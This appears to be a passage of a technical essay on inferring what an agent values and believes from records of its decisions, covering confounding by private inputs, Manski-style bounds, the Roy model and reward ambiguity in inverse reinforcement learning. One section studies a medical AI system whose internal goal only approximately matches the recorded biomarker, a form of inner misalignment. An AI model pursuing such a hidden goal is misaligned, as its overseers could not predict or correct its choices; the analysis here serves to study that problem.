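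After this step, Theorems 1 to 6 make no further use of how often the agent took each decision. The observer learns from the records how the environment responds to each decision, and attributes that knowledge to the agent by assuming that the agent is grounded. The agent's choices in the original environment can only be used to check the assumptions. If the medical system usually gave treatment 0 before the shift, although treatment 1 cures more patients, then the system is not grounded, does not maximise expected utility, or cares about something other than recovery.

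The third line of the derivation also requires the records to include every input the agent uses. If the records leave out the doctor's blood pressure reading, the same formula gives a survival rate of 74% for the drug instead of 25%.

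## When the agent acts on inputs the observer does not record

Lemma 1 treats cases with the same recorded inputs as interchangeable. A private input W breaks this, because the agent can use W to sort those cases before it decides. Let c again stand for the recorded inputs, and suppose the agent has nothing else to go on besides c and W. The success rate in the records and the success rate if everyone got decision d are then

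```
P(Y=1 | d, c)      =  sum over w of  P(Y=1 | do(d), w, c) · P(w | d, c)
P(Y=1 | do(d), c)  =  sum over w of  P(Y=1 | do(d), w, c) · P(w | c)
```

Both lines average the same success rates, but with different weights. The success rate in the records weights each value of W by how common that value is among the cases that got d, while the effect of d weights it by how common it is among all cases. In the opening example, 74% of the patients who took the drug had high blood pressure, compared with 24% of all patients. The drug saves every patient with high blood pressure and 1.6% of the others, so the weights in the records give a survival rate of 74% and the correct weights give 25%.

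*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes the same problem for a computer that learns to plan from a doctor's records. The records omit information such as early warning signs and clinical intuition. The computer can estimate what happened next to patients with a given recorded condition and treatment, but the estimate depends on how the doctor chose patients for that treatment. A new policy that uses only the recorded condition would choose patients differently, so the estimate would be wrong for it.

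### Harmful and harmless private inputs

The weights in the two lines are the same if the agent ignores W. Different weights don't matter if d works equally well at every value of W. A private input is therefore harmful only if it is related to the decision and is also related to the outcome by some route other than the decision.

Suppose a doctor prescribes whichever of two drugs the ward has in stock, and the stock is unrelated to how ill the patients are. The stock level is a private input, but it works like a coin flip, so the two groups of patients are comparable. It also helps the observer, because Lemma 1 applies only if some patients of every kind get each drug. The lapses of the doctor in the opening example are harmless for the same reason.

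A cause of the outcome doesn't confound the decision either if it is unrelated to everything the agent acts on. A patient's fitness, which neither party sees, is such a cause, so fit patients are equally common in both groups. Such a cause still creates uncertainty about what happens when a shift fixes blood pressure, as in the medical example. But a cause the agent never sees directly can still confound the decision through something the agent does see. In the opening example, the doctor never sees resistance but sees blood pressure, which depends on it.

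The harmful inputs are the ones that a good agent uses. An agent that maximises Y has no reason to respond to something unrelated to Y, except to break a tie. If such an agent gives different treatments to patients with the same recorded inputs, and the treatments' success rates differ, it must have a private input that bears on the outcome, because otherwise it would give all of those patients the better treatment. An observer who thinks the agent is choosing well therefore can't also assume that the difference in success rates is the effect of the treatment.

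As an extreme case, suppose an infection has two equally common strains, W = 0 and W = 1, and each of two treatments, 0 and 1, cures only the strain with the same number. The doctor learns the strain from a laboratory test that the records omit, and always gives the matching treatment (D = W). In the records, half the patients get each treatment and everyone recovers. But if everyone got the same treatment, only half would recover, whichever treatment it was.

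A hospital where both treatments cure everyone and the doctor flips a coin would produce the same records, however many patients the observer follows. This second doctor is indifferent between the treatments for every patient, while the first has a preference gap of 1 or −1 for every patient and depends completely on the test.

### What is left of the earlier bounds

Bellot and colleagues derive their bounds for an observer who knows the distribution of outcomes under each decision. When the agent acts on a private input, passive records no longer supply these distributions. The bounds below are newly derived for this case by the same method and do not appear in their paper. They apply within any group of cases with the same recorded inputs, so the formulas leave out c.

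Take two decisions, 1 and 0, and a shift that fixes a variable Z at z. To find the average utility of decision 1 after the shift, the observer can use only the cases where the agent chose 1 and Z was already z. Any other case could turn out either way. With a yes-or-no utility, this gives

low(1) = P(D=1, z, Y=1)

high(0) = P(D=0, z, Y=1) + 1 − P(D=0, z)

and the gap in favour of decision 1 is at least

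low(1) − high(0) = P(D=1, z, Y=1) + P(D=0, z, Y=0) − 1

This looks like the simplified form of Theorem 1, but both probabilities come from a single set of records. No case can have both D = 1 and D = 0, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1 and the bound is never positive. The observer can't rule out either decision, however common z is and however different the success rates are. With more than two decisions, the same holds for every pair.

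In the favourable example for Theorem 1, 90% of patients had Z = z, the success rates among them were 90% and 20%, and the minimum gap was 0.53. If these figures come from passive records in which each decision was taken half the time, the minimum gap falls to 0.405 + 0.36 − 1 = −0.235. In the medical example, the gap in favour of treatment 1 was between −0.4 and 0.8. With passive records split evenly, the range widens to between −0.7 and 0.9.

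The gap in these formulas is an average over the private input:

average gap = sum over w of P(w) · gap(1 over 0, given w)

The average gap describes what the agent would prefer if it lost the input. For the doctor in the opening example, the average is 0.2375 × 0.3 − 0.7625 × 0.29 = −0.15, which is the gap for the colleague without a blood pressure cuff. The average is also the gap that matters to an official who wants to impose one treatment on everybody. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) gives the example of panels that write clinical guidelines. A panel can tailor its advice only to facts that everyone records, whereas a clinician can also use facts about the patient that the guidelines ignore.

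If the agent keeps its private input after the shift, the observer is no better off. To be sure that the agent will never choose 0, the observer would have to know that the gap in favour of 1 is positive at every value of W. This would imply that the average gap is positive, which the observer can't establish.

### The optimality constraint

So far the bounds have used only the results of the agent's choices, and ignored the fact that the agent chose them for a reason. Suppose now that the observer knows Y is the agent's utility, that the agent maximises it, and that the agent is right about the outcomes to expect at each value of its private input. Whenever the agent chooses d, the alternative d′ then has no higher expected utility at that value of W. Averaging over all the occasions when the agent chose d gives

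E[Y_{d′} | D=d] ≤ E[Y | D=d]

where Y_{d′} is the outcome the case would have had under d′. This is the optimality constraint. The right side is a success rate in the records. The left side is something nobody has observed, namely how the patients who got d would have done with the other treatment. The earlier bounds allowed this to be anything up to 1, and the constraint limits it to the success rate that those patients actually had.

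For example, suppose a doctor gives each treatment half the time, and 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 30% with treatment 0. Let a be the recovery rate that the treatment 1 patients would have had with treatment 0, and b the rate that the treatment 0 patients would have had with treatment 1. If everyone got treatment 1, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5b, and if everyone got treatment 0, it would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5a. Therefore

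average gap = 0.15 + 0.5b − 0.5a

Without the constraint, a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the average gap is between −0.35 and 0.65. With the constraint, a is at most 0.6 and b is at most 0.3. The smallest gap is then 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.15 and the largest is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The constraint reduces the width of the range from 1 to 0.45.

The general version uses the same steps. The average gap is

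P(D=1, Y=1) + b · P(D=0) − P(D=0, Y=1) − a · P(D=1)

The constraint says that b · P(D=0) is at most P(D=0, Y=1), and that a · P(D=1) is at most P(D=1, Y=1). Taking one term at its maximum and the other at zero gives

−P(D=0, Y=1) ≤ average gap ≤ P(D=1, Y=1)

The range always contains zero, so even an observer who is certain that the agent chooses well can't tell which treatment the agent would prefer if it lacked its private input. The observer can learn at most that one treatment is at least as good as the other on average, and only when one of the two probabilities is zero.

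The width of the range is P(Y=1), the overall success rate. The constraint therefore narrows the range most for agents with poor results, because an informed agent that fails most of the time must be facing cases where the alternative would mostly have failed too. In the example of the two strains, everyone recovers, so the constraint leaves the range at −0.5 to 0.5.

For the doctor in the opening example, the constraint narrows the range from (−0.302, 0.698) to (−0.227, 0.215). The new range includes the true value, −0.15, but no longer includes the 42-point difference in survival. An observer who assumes only that the doctor is well informed and wants patients to survive can therefore reject that difference as a measure of the drug's effect.

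No analysis of the same records could tighten these bounds. In the example of the doctor with the 60% and 30% recovery rates, suppose the private input is whether a case is mild or severe. Suppose also that half the cases are mild, and that the doctor gives treatment 1 to mild cases and treatment 0 to severe ones. The following three hospitals would all produce the same records.

| | Mild: treatment 1, treatment 0 | Severe: treatment 1, treatment 0 | Average gap | Value of knowing severity |
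|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hospital C | 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

In every row, the doctor's choice is at least as good as the alternative for each kind of patient. (Hospitals A and B involve ties. If the doctor must strictly prefer every choice, the gap can get arbitrarily close to −0.15 and 0.30 but can't reach them.) In hospital A, treatment 1 looks twice as good in the records, although treatment 0 is better on average.

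Optimality doesn't help with the shift do(z) either. Wherever the agent chose 1, the two decisions might have been equally good, as they are for mild cases in hospital A. The observer has never seen decision 1 with Z at z in cases where the agent chose 0 or where Z would have had another value, so decision 1 might always fail in those cases. The gap in favour of 1 is then zero or negative, and the agent's past choices are still optimal.

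### What the private input is worth

The last column of the table shows how much the recovery rate would fall if the doctor lost the private input and gave everyone the treatment that is best on average. An observer can also bound this fall. The records show a recovery rate of 45% with the input. If everyone got treatment 1, the rate would be at least 30%, because 30% of patients got treatment 1 and recovered. The optimality constraint implies that no single treatment can do better than 45%. So the best single treatment has a recovery rate between 30% and 45%, and losing the private input would lower the recovery rate by between 0 and 15 percentage points.

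In general, its value lies between zero and the smaller of P(D=1, Y=1) and P(D=0, Y=1). For the two strains, the range is 0 to 0.5. The laboratory test is worth 0.5 and the coin is worth 0, so the two doctors are at opposite ends of the range even though their records are identical.

Manski and Sheshinski provide a way to check this, using a formula from earlier work by Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani for the value of private information to a decision-maker who uses it perfectly. This value equals the share of people for whom the best overall treatment is the wrong one, multiplied by their average gain from switching. If treatment 1 is best overall, the patients who gain are the half who got treatment 0, and they gain 0.3 − b on average. Since b is between 0 and 0.3, the value is between 0 and 0.15, which agrees with the direct calculation. If treatment 0 is best overall, the formula gives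 0.5 × (0.6 − a). Treatment 0 can be best overall only if a is at least 0.3, so the range is again 0 to 0.15.

### Manski's bounds and the Roy model

Economists had already obtained the bounds on the average gap when studying how to infer the effects of sentencing from judges' decisions. Manski and Nagin (1998) studied young offenders in Utah in *Bounding Disagreements about Treatment Effects*. Tabarrok (2008) works through their method in his lecture notes, *Manski Bounds*. The data cover 13,197 juveniles from the early 1970s. Judges sent 11% of them to residential treatment, and 77% of this group reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the rest.

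Without assumptions about the judges, residential treatment could change the reoffending rate by anything from about −55 to +45 percentage points. Manski and Nagin then assume that each judge picks the sentence most likely to prevent reoffending and has accurate expectations. They call this outcome optimisation. In Tabarrok's notation y = 1 means that the offender reoffends, and the effect of residential treatment on reoffending lies between

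−P(residential, did not reoffend) and P(not residential, did not reoffend)

If success means not reoffending, the signs reverse and the formula becomes the one derived above. With the Utah figures, residential treatment can raise the success rate by at most 0.11 × 0.23, or 2.5 percentage points, and can lower it by up to 0.89 × 0.41, or 36.5 points. Tabarrok also gives ranges by number of earlier referrals to the juvenile courts. The effect on reoffending is between −2 and +50 points for offenders with no earlier referrals and between −4 and +13 for those with two or more. The width of each range equals the group's success rate, so the second range is narrower because most offenders in that group reoffended whatever their sentence.

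The Roy model, named after a 1951 paper on how people sort themselves into occupations, provides another check. In *Sharp Bounds for the Roy Model*, Mourifié, Henry and Méango (2017) study a simplified version in which each person knows exactly how they would do in each of two sectors and enters the one where they would do better. If they would do equally well in both, the model allows either choice.

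That is a much stronger assumption than optimality. The doctor with the 60% and 30% rates has only a general idea of each patient's chances, whereas a doctor in the Roy model knows whether each patient would recover with each treatment. With yes-or-no outcomes, a patient who fails in the Roy model would have failed with either treatment, since otherwise the doctor would have picked the one that worked. The recovery rate if everyone got treatment 1 is therefore between P(D=1, Y=1) and P(Y=1), or 30% to 45% in the example. For treatment 0 it is 15% to 45%. The optimality constraint gives the same ranges, and the same range for the average gap, from −0.15 to 0.30. So these ranges don't depend on whether the agent knows a little or everything, as long as it uses what it knows correctly.

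The choice between the Roy model and the optimality constraint matters for questions about individuals. In the Roy model, no patient who failed to recover would have recovered with the other treatment. Under the optimality constraint, up to 35% of patients could have failed to recover when the other treatment would have worked. This figure consists of all of the 20% who got treatment 1 and did not recover, and 15% who got treatment 0 and did not recover. The doctor may have made the best choice for each type of patient and still been unlucky with many individuals. Mourifié and colleagues point out more generally that the Roy model implies an inequality between actual and unseen outcomes, and that an analyst who keeps only the inequality loses information about how each person's two outcomes are related. For yes-or-no outcomes, their inequality is the optimality constraint.

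### Does the agent really maximise?

Records of decisions and outcomes can never refute the optimality constraint, so an observer who has only these records and relies on the constraint must assume that it holds. Whatever the success rates are, the alternative might have failed in every case, which would make every choice at least as good as the alternative. Mourifié and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the Roy model with yes-or-no outcomes.

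The constraint assumes that the agent is competent, and it can give a false answer. The doctor from Bareinboim and colleagues, who acts on age, is an example. In the records, nobody recovers with treatment 0, and 30% of all patients get treatment 1 and recover. The constraint therefore puts the average recovery rate under treatment 1 minus the rate under treatment 0 between 0 and 0.3. But treatment 0 is better on average, and the true difference is −0.1. The range without the constraint, from −0.5 to 0.5, contains the true value.

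Occasional mistakes need not violate the constraint, because it concerns averages. The doctor in the opening example goes against the blood pressure reading one time in ten, but the good choices outweigh the mistakes in both groups of patients. Of those who took the drug, 74% survived, and 60% would have survived without it. Of those who did not take it, 32% survived, and 5% would have survived with it.

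For larger mistakes, Bellot and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent reliably avoids a decision only if the alternative is better by more than some amount λ. Here, that assumption raises the upper limit on each unseen success rate by λ. If λ is 0.1 in the example with the 60% and 30% rates, a can be as high as 0.7 and b as high as 0.4, and the range for the average gap widens from [−0.15, 0.30] to [−0.20, 0.35]. It is hard for the observer to justify a particular value of λ.

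Additional data can make the premise testable. An agent that maximises Y with accurate beliefs must do at least as well as it would by giving everyone the same treatment. Suppose a trial shows that treatment 1 cures 50% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%. Manski and Sheshinski restate Manski's 1997 result that the success rate when people choose freely could be anywhere from 0 to 90%, depending on how well they choose. For a maximiser with accurate beliefs, it must be at least 50%. A rate of 45% would show that the agent has mistaken beliefs, makes mistakes or wants something else. A rate above 50% would show that the agent's choices are related to what works for each patient, because Manski and Sheshinski prove that choices unrelated to this can't beat the best single treatment.

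Mourifié and colleagues show that a variable that affects the success of only one treatment can make the Roy model testable without a trial. Suppose the manufacturer changes treatment 1 between two years, while treatment 0 and the patients stay the same. In the first year, 35% of all patients get treatment 0 and recover, so giving everyone treatment 0 would cure at least 35% in either year. If only 30% of all patients recover in the second year, the doctor did worse that year than by giving everyone treatment 0, and the observer can reject the premise.

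*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey, describes a related test that Mourifié and colleagues applied to students' choice of college major. The test uses a variable such as parental education, which may raise a graduate's wages in either field but plausibly doesn't lower them. If students know their prospects and pick the better-paying field, as the Roy model assumes, graduates with more educated parents should earn at least as much as other graduates. If they earn less, the model is wrong. The test is weaker when students have imperfect information, because lower earnings could also mean that students with more educated parents know less about their own prospects.

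### Are its beliefs accurate?

The optimality constraint doesn't require accurate beliefs about everything. Manski and Sheshinski discuss clinicians who choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, based on how likely they think the patient is to be ill. The two options are equally good at some threshold probability, and a clinician chooses correctly if their estimate is on the same side of that threshold as the true probability, however large the error. If the threshold is 30%, a clinician who estimates a 40% risk at 90% still makes the right choice, but one who estimates a 32% risk at 28% makes the wrong one.

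So an agent with very inaccurate beliefs can satisfy the constraint, and the bounds will then be correct for what the treatments do but not for what the agent *believes* they do. To bound those beliefs correctly, the observer needs the agent's expectations to match the success rates in the records and to be correct at each value of the private input. A doctor who knows how well each treatment works on average but misreads scans could be right about everything in the official statistics and still violate the constraint.

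If the observer drops the assumption of accurate beliefs about outcomes, the agent's choices still contain some information. The agent must believe that the gap in favour of treatment 1 is between 0 and 1 whenever it chooses 1, and between −1 and 0 whenever it chooses 0. As long as it is right about how often each value of its private input occurs, its own average gap satisfies

−P(D=0) ≤ average gap ≤ P(D=1)

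For the doctor who gives each treatment half the time, this range is −0.5 to 0.5, compared with −0.15 to 0.30 when the doctor's beliefs about outcomes are accurate. The range is more informative about an agent that nearly always makes the same choice. An agent that chooses treatment 1 in 95% of cases can't believe that treatment 0 is more than 5 percentage points better on average. This bound depends only on how often the agent makes each choice, which Theorems 1 to 6 don't use.

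### Is Y what it wants?

The Utah study shows how much the observer's inferences depend on assuming the right utility. Manski and Nagin compare outcome optimisation with the skimming model, in which judges send the offenders most likely to reoffend to residential treatment, whether or not it helps. Tabarrok suggests that judges might do this to punish these offenders, to avoid looking soft, or to protect themselves if an offender commits another crime.

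Under skimming, offenders sentenced to residential treatment would have reoffended more than the others whichever sentence both groups received, so the true effect of residential treatment on reoffending is at most the recorded difference between the groups. For offenders with one earlier referral, the effect ranges from −65 to +7 percentage points under skimming and from −3 to +26 under outcome optimisation. These ranges overlap, so the effect might be the same in both models.

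Manski and Nagin then add the assumption that the judicial district influences the sentence but not how well the treatment works. The effect must then lie within every district's range, which narrows the possible values to the overlap of those ranges. For the same offenders, outcome optimisation now implies that residential treatment raises reoffending by 7 to 19 points, and skimming implies that it lowers reoffending by 8 to 59 points. The observer can now tell whether the treatment helps or harms, but the answer depends on what the judges were trying to do.

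## When the observer cannot see what the agent values

Manski and Nagin compared two specific aims that judges might have. Observers often have less specific information, such as a recorded outcome that probably resembles what the agent wants. Bellot and colleagues use the medical AI system to work out how much an observer can infer from such a resemblance.

### A utility that resembles the recorded outcome

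In this version of the example, the records contain a biomarker Y, which is 1 for healthy patients, and the system maximises Y\*, its own notion of disease progression. Bellot and colleagues call this approximate inner alignment. They assume that when the biomarker indicates health, the system's notion usually does too:

P_d(Y\* = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z) ≥ α

for every treatment d and every blood pressure z. The system is still grounded, so it is right about how each treatment affects Y\*. The observer wants to know which treatment it will choose once a second drug fixes Z at 1.

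If the records included Y\*, Theorem 1 would give

gap(1 over 0) ≥ P_1(z, Y\*=1) − P_0(z, Y\*=1) + P_0(z) − 1

Without Y\*, the observer has to take the worst case for the first two terms. Under treatment 1, at least a share α of the patients with Z = z and Y = 1 also have Y\* = 1, but perhaps none of those with Y = 0 do. The first term is therefore at least α · P_1(z, Y=1). Under treatment 0, every patient with Z = z might have Y\* = 1, so the second term can be as large as P_0(z), which cancels the third. This leaves

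gap(1 over 0) ≥ α · P_1(z, Y=1) − 1

gap(0 over 1) ≥ α · P_0(z, Y=1) − 1

In the medical example, the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. With α = 0.9, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the observer records the utility itself. With α = 0, both bounds are −1, so the observer learns nothing.

These bounds can never be positive, even if α is 1 and every patient already has Z = z. The assumption covers only patients whose biomarker indicates health. A system that is satisfied with every outcome (Y\* is always 1) meets it perfectly, and has no preference between the treatments. To rule out a decision, the observer also needs a limit on how often Y\* is 1 when Y is 0. Bellot and colleagues don't derive this case, but if that limit is β, the same steps give

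gap(d over d′) ≥ α · P_d(z, Y=1) + (1 − β) · P_d′(z, Y=0) − 1

In the favourable example for Theorem 1, setting α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 lowers the minimum gap from 0.53 to 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.72 − 1, or about 0.38, and the observer can still rule out d′. With α = 0.9 and no limit β, the minimum gap is −0.27.

The observer doesn't have to assume anything about how Y and Y\* are related after the shift. The second drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure was already 1, so the original relation still holds among them. For everyone else, the bounds allow any value of Y\*, even one unrelated to the biomarker.

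The observer needs a value of α for the original environment, but the records can't supply one because they don't contain Y\*. Bellot and colleagues suggest that Y\* has some relation to Y because pursuing Y\* probably served the system well in training, where developers measured success by Y. That is plausible, but it doesn't give a value for α.

The system's earlier choices don't help in this example. If it used to prefer treatment 1, then Y\* = 1 was at least as common under treatment 1 as under treatment 0. But this might have been entirely due to patients with Z = 0, whose blood pressure is about to change, so the gap after the shift could still be −0.64.

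### Explanations that fit any behaviour

An agent with constant utility is indifferent among all its options, so anything it does is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of experiments can therefore rule out that an agent is indifferent. They don't require a learning method to recognise indifferent agents, because an indifferent agent can behave exactly like one with definite aims. A method that always recognised indifferent agents would sometimes mistake an agent with definite aims for an indifferent one.

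Even after ruling out constant utility, an observer can always explain the choices of an agent that has one best action in each situation by giving that action a positive reward and every other action zero. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch describe this explanation in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, the observer could suppose that a doctor prescribes a drug to patients with high blood pressure because the doctor likes prescribing it to them. This fits the records perfectly but doesn't show whether the doctor wants patients to survive.

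Beliefs provide further explanations of this kind. Suppose a doctor treats some patients and not others, and nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups. Perhaps the doctor thinks that 10% of patients are ill, that treating an ill patient gains 9 units of utility, and that treating a healthy one loses 1. Since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1, the doctor is indifferent, and any pattern of treatment is optimal. If the observer knows that the doctor correctly believes 30% of patients are ill, a gain of 7 and a loss of 3 explain the choices equally well.

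The same trick works for any number of actions. Suppose there is one state of the world for each action the agent sometimes takes, and the agent thinks these states are equally likely. Each of these actions has utility 1 in its own state and 0 in the others, and actions the agent never takes have utility 0 in every state. The agent is then indifferent among all the actions it takes, although it cares a great deal about which state it is in.

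To rule out such explanations, the observer needs to know something about both beliefs and utilities. If the doctor believes that 30% of patients are ill, and the gain and loss are 9 and 1, treating is better than not treating by 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2 units on average. A doctor who leaves some patients untreated must then be making mistakes or have a private input.

### Trading probability against utility

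Even when an agent has strict preferences, more than one combination of probabilities and utilities can explain its choices. Expected utility is the sum, over the possible states, of each state's probability times the utility of the outcome there. If we multiply a state's probability by some factor and divide all the utilities in that state by the same factor, no product changes. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so when one rises another must fall.

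Here are two doctors who can treat a patient or wait, without knowing whether the patient is ill:

| | Patient ill | Patient healthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A:** probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Treat | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| **Doctor B:** probability | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Treat | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

Doctor B thinks illness is half as likely as Doctor A does, but cares twice as much about what happens to a patient who is ill. Both doctors treat, and both prefer treating by the same margin, 0.05. They would also agree about any other option if their utilities for it differed by the same factors.

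Securities that pay a dollar in only one state don't let an observer tell the doctors apart either. Suppose a dollar is worth v to Doctor A in both states, so that a security that pays if the patient is ill and one that pays if the patient is healthy are each worth 0.5v. To Doctor B, a dollar is worth 2v if the patient is ill and (2/3)v if the patient is healthy, so the securities are worth 0.25 × 2v and 0.75 × (2/3)v, which both equal 0.5v. An observer who sees that both doctors are indifferent between the securities would conclude that both think illness has a probability of 50%, when Doctor B thinks it is 25%.

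Savage avoided this problem by adopting the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This rules out Doctor B, and the rankings of securities then determine a unique probability. The economist Edi Karni objected that the agent's choices don't justify the convention. Savage's axioms require the agent to *rank* outcomes the same way in every state, which observers can test. Doctor B passes this test because a dollar is better than nothing whether or not the patient is ill. The convention therefore selects one of many probabilities that fit the choices, which may not be the one the agent holds.

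Jacques Drèze, another economist, objected that utility often depends on the state, since money may be worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it. He also showed that observers can learn more from choices that affect which state occurs. Doctor A can get at most 0.4 if the patient is ill and 0.9 if the patient is healthy, and so would want to prevent the illness. Doctor B can get at most 0.8 if the patient is ill and 0.6 if the patient is healthy, and so would not want to prevent it. Bets on the patient's health would not have revealed this difference.

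If the records show who turned out to be ill, and the doctor is grounded, the observer knows the doctor's probability and can tell A from B. Otherwise, whether the difference matters depends on what changes. Suppose both doctors learn that 40% of patients at a new hospital are ill. Doctor A's gap in favour of treatment becomes 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.02, and Doctor B's becomes 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2, so only Doctor B would treat. But if they stay at the old hospital and get a blood test with known error rates, they will make the same choice after every test result. Each result multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor for both doctors, so A's two products stay proportional to B's.

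### Rewards that fit a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour over many steps. The agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. It maximises total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. In the standard version of the problem, the observer knows the agent's whole policy, every transition probability and the discount factor, but not the reward.

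Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the rewards that fit a perfect maximiser when the reward depends only on the state. Amin and Singh restate the result: a policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R, one for each state, if and only if

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here P_a contains the transition probabilities for action a, P_π contains those for the agent's policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each starting state. The inequality means that the agent never gains by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. The conditions are linear in R, so they usually allow a whole region of possible rewards, and R = 0 always satisfies them.

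A perfect maximiser reveals which action is best, but not by how much. Cao and colleagues study an agent that gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, with weight λ, and so takes every action some of the time. The frequencies of its actions reveal how much better one is than another, yet the reward is still ambiguous. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function fits the policy and makes v(s) the agent's total value from state s:

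reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next state)

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, namely the values of v.

For example, suppose a mouse can stay in its compartment or move to the other one, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and it always chooses each action half the time. Setting v to 0 everywhere gives the same reward for every action. Setting v to 0 in compartment A and 2 in compartment B gives, after adding a constant, these rewards:

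```
In A:  stay 0,  move −1
In B:  stay 1,  move  2
```

With these rewards, the mouse loses 1 now when it moves from A to B, but it reaches a compartment worth 2 more, which it discounts to 1. When it moves back, it gains 1 now and loses 1 later. The mouse is indifferent at every step, just as it would be if all the rewards were equal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) extends this analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state. It proves that, for two common models of agents that choose better actions more often, the policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is the trade-off between present and future in the mouse example, called potential shaping. The other redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If a treatment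 leads to recovery or relapse with equal probability, an agent that gets 1 for recovery and 0 for relapse behaves exactly like one that gets 0 for recovery and 1 for relapse. Because the reward can depend on the treatment as well as the result, the agent's choices among other treatments may not reveal which of these rewards it has.

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent's choices depend on its rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that simple models of this relationship are accurate for people. They also cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning the relationship and the reward together from one stream of behaviour. This approach always leaves some badly wrong solutions, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. For example, an agent that minimises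 a reward behaves just like one that maximises the negative of that reward.

### Predicting choices in a changed environment

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that if two rewards differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, a perfect maximiser behaves the same way under both in every environment. They call this representational unidentifiability, and distinguish it from ambiguity that experiments can remove. In their simulations, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares where the highest reward was 10. When they inferred the rewards from the agent's full policy in one maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best method they tried. They also prove that an experimenter who can set all the transition probabilities can recover the rewards as precisely as desired, up to scale and constant, unless the agent is indifferent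 to everything. The result requires the agent to know these probabilities too, which prevents the kind of trade-off that made Doctors A and B look alike.

Rewards that differ only by potential shaping can lead to different choices if the discount factor changes. Suppose something makes the mouse care only about immediate reward. If all rewards are equal, it will still choose each action half the time. With the other set of rewards, it will stay in A 73% of the time and leave B 73% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant from the agent's choices in two environments with different discount factors or transition probabilities, provided the environments differ enough and the reward is the same in both. The two discount factors in the mouse example meet their condition.

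If the transition probabilities change instead, the prediction depends on exactly what the mouse is rewarded for, which the observer cannot tell from its original choices. Suppose the door jams, so that a mouse that tries to leave A stays there. If the penalty of 1 was for *arriving* in B, the mouse no longer incurs it, and the two sets of rewards predict the same behaviour. If the penalty was for *trying to move*, the mouse still incurs it and will usually choose to stay.

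Redistribution is more serious. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change for some action in some state, that action's average reward in that state can be anything after the change. This is consistent with the result that two environments are enough, because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which rules out redistribution. An observer who relies on their result therefore assumes that the agent cares about where an action leads only because of the rewards it can collect from there.

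Suppose the treatment's chance of recovery rises from 50% to 60%. Rewards of 48 for recovery and −47 for relapse average 0.5 before the change and 10 after it. The rewards have to be this extreme because the change is so small. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and still average 0.5 before the change, the new average can only be between 0.4 and 0.6. So the theorem's conclusion is much less alarming for small changes if the observer can put limits on the rewards.

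Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use such limits to measure how much loss the ambiguity could cause. They choose the policy whose worst possible loss, over all the rewards that fit the data, is smallest, whereas most existing methods pick one of those rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Suppose the alternative to the treatment has a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Someone who always picks the treatment, or never does, could lose up to 0.1. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 0.05.

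### Hidden rewards and hidden variables

The ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning remains even when the observer knows exactly how the environment works. By contrast, the observer in the original medical example knew the system's goal but not what its subjective model predicted after the shift.

In the version with the biomarker, the observer faces both problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Suppose experimenters fix everyone's blood pressure at 1 and find that treatment 1 produces a healthy biomarker in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%. If the system wants a healthy biomarker, its preference gap is exactly 0.6. If the observer knows only that α is at least 0.9, the lower bound on the gap is 0.9 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.28. If the system chose treatment 1 in this experiment, the observer would learn that the gap is not negative, but would not learn whether the system cares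 about the biomarker.

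## Separating preferences from private information

Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants before their trials. The judge may be lenient, or may be strict but good at telling which defendants are harmless. An observer who knows neither what the judge values nor what the judge knows about each defendant faces the problems of the last two sections together.

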